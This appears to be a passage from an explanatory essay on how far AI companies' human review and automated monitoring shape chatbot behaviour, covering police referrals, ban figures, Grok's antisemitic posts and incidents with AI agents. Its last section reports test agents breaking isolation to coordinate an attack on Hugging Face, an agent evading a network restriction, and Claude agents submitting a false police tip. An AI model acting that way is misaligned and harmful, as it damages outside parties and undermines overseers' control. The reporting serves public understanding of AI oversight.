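Named sources have confirmed the main facts. OpenAI said that it had considered alerting the police, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026)). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not telling the police about the banned account (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

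People at OpenAI had read the conversations eight months before the shooting, but accounts differ on why the company didn't tell the police. Business Today reports that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but were overruled by the global affairs team, whose work includes public relations. If that is true, the reviewers recognized the danger but lacked the power to act on it. Otherwise, the threshold was probably too high or the staff misjudged the case.

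The user also got around the ban easily, by opening a second account, and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the shooting.

OpenAI has since said that its criteria for calling the police are flexible, and that a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

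Anthropic also refers threats to the authorities. On September 26, 2026, a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Software flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and Anthropic told the authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, court records list a felony charge dated September 30. The woman said she had been using Claude as a diary.

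Reviewers can also report someone who turns out to pose little danger. On November 24, a man in South Korea threatened in a Claude conversation to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic contacted the FBI, and Korean police searched his home on December 2 and found no explosives. He said he had been angry at Claude's answers and was swearing as a joke. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) notes that the reports do not explain how the company first noticed the conversation.

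Rijo describes a case in which Brazilian authorities held a man for 54 days after OpenAI reported his conversations about killing his son and attacking police. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not judge whether ChatGPT had encouraged or discouraged him. Microsoft's 2023 statement about reviewing Bing users' prompts similarly did not mention reviewing Bing's replies.

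### How much could the reviewers be reading?

At ChatGPT's August 2025 volume of about 3 billion messages a day, 200 referrals in a quarter would be one for every 1.4 billion messages. Reviewers must read many more conversations than they refer, but OpenAI hasn't published how many. Rijo points out that OpenAI also gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no figures from an earlier quarter for comparison.

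Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures come from three editions of its transparency page: Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) for the second half, and Anthropic (2026) for the first half of 2026. The percentages are calculated from these rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
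|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The latest figure works out to about 44 bans a minute. If a person had spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would have needed about 219 reviewers on duty at all times, or roughly 920 full-time employees. A large company could hire that many people, so the count alone doesn't prove that software made most of the decisions. But hiring them would be strange for a company that describes its classifiers as the main means of detection.

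The number of bans is also weak evidence of how Claude behaves. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, and it does not publish how many bans had each cause. Appeals may have succeeded more often in 2026 because Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to reverse them.

Anthropic's child-safety figures show more clearly how much of the detection is automatic. The company made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Software found the material in 97 percent of them, 12,614 by comparing files with known abuse images and 2,018 by using a classifier for new images. People may have confirmed these reports before Anthropic sent them.

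OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports over the same six months. It does not show how many people reviewed them.

The companies' summaries for the European Union have the same gap. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes automated systems "supplemented by human oversight" but doesn't give the number of reviewers, and neither does Anthropic's overview. Both companies put their detailed data in separate templates. The most useful figures would be the share of conversations that a person reads, how long it usually takes for someone to read a flagged one, and the number of replies that classifiers block. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's report on government requests also leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

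OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

Users can report bad answers, but this does not guarantee a quick response. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate describes its test of the company's reporting system. Someone at OpenAI may have read the reports without replying, but a user who complained about an answer would have had little reason to think that anyone was correcting it.

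Constant human moderation is therefore a poor explanation for how well chatbots usually behave. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT where a film is showing and gets a civil answer. The conversation contains nothing for software to flag, so an employee is very unlikely to see it, and nobody approved the answer beforehand. Tests of models running without classifiers also support this conclusion.

Reviewers could still improve the average conversation by banning people who try to provoke a chatbot. The effect might be large when a company bans millions of accounts in six months. But a ban changes who talks to the chatbot, so it can't explain why the chatbot is polite to everyone else.

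### Grok's 16 hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users who tag it on X, formerly Twitter. Its replies are public, as Tay's tweets were. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler."

xAI deleted posts and disabled Grok's text replies that day. It apologized on July 12 and blamed a change to the code that prepared users' posts for Grok. By its account, the change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally restored some old instructions. These told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. If the post was extremist, Grok tended to follow it. The change was active for 16 hours.

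xAI stressed that the fault was separate from the language model. This is probably fair as an account of what changed that night, but the model still wrote the posts. An instruction to be blunt need not lead to praise for Hitler, so the model's training evidently did not hold up well under a few bad lines. Critics also pointed to another instruction, which xAI had published days earlier, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed that line as well. The two sets of instructions could easily have reinforced each other.

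| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A repeat command, plus bad training data or learning from users | Old instructions restored by a code change, according to xAI |
| Correction time | Probably several hours, less than 16 | Less than 16 hours |
| Deletions | Microsoft deleted many tweets | xAI deleted many posts |
| Main fix | Microsoft shut Tay down for good | xAI removed the instructions, promised a filter and brought Grok back |

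The 16-hour figures for Tay and Grok match by coincidence. Tay was public for 16 hours in total, while Grok's faulty change was active for 16 hours. Grok's correction time must be somewhat shorter, since its first bad post would have come some time after the change. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, and the change stayed active until about three that afternoon, so at least three hours passed between noticing the posts and stopping them.

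This delay occurred even though xAI had said two months earlier, in May 2025, that it was setting up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The company made that commitment after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It is unclear whether the team was working by July. If it was, it may have shortened the episode, but it did not keep the posts from the public.

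xAI also said on July 8 that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A check at that point sits where a human gatekeeper would have sat, and it could have stopped many of Tay's tweets too. Nothing in the statement suggests that people would approve the posts, and xAI did not publish test results showing how much the filter caught.

Grok's next major failure was producing sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it made about 3 million of them over 11 days from December 29, 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted image generation to paying users on January 9, 2026, and said the following week that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

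### When chatbots can act

Reading a model's messages afterward is less useful when the model can use other computer systems, because deleting the messages does not undo what it did. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

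Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One person would have needed 583 hours to read all of that material at 30 seconds per item, but an automatic alert that isolated agents were communicating would have been enough to make an OpenAI employee look.

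Agents write so much text so quickly that software has to do most of the monitoring. People can then decide whether to stop a run. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, along with internal work on its next model that did not meet stronger controls. In September, Altman pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That same month, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days.

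Anthropic's agents have also sent forms to real organizations during tests. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online police form claiming to have seen someone who matched a suspect's description. The Philadelphia police later disclosed the tip. Other Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which never processed them. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact, and it restricted some internet access during testing.

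Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that someone with the authority to stop a model should be able to do so at any point, even partway through a task. This kind of control would be a form of live monitoring. It would have helped Hugging Face only if someone at OpenAI had known during those three days in July that a model needed to be stopped.
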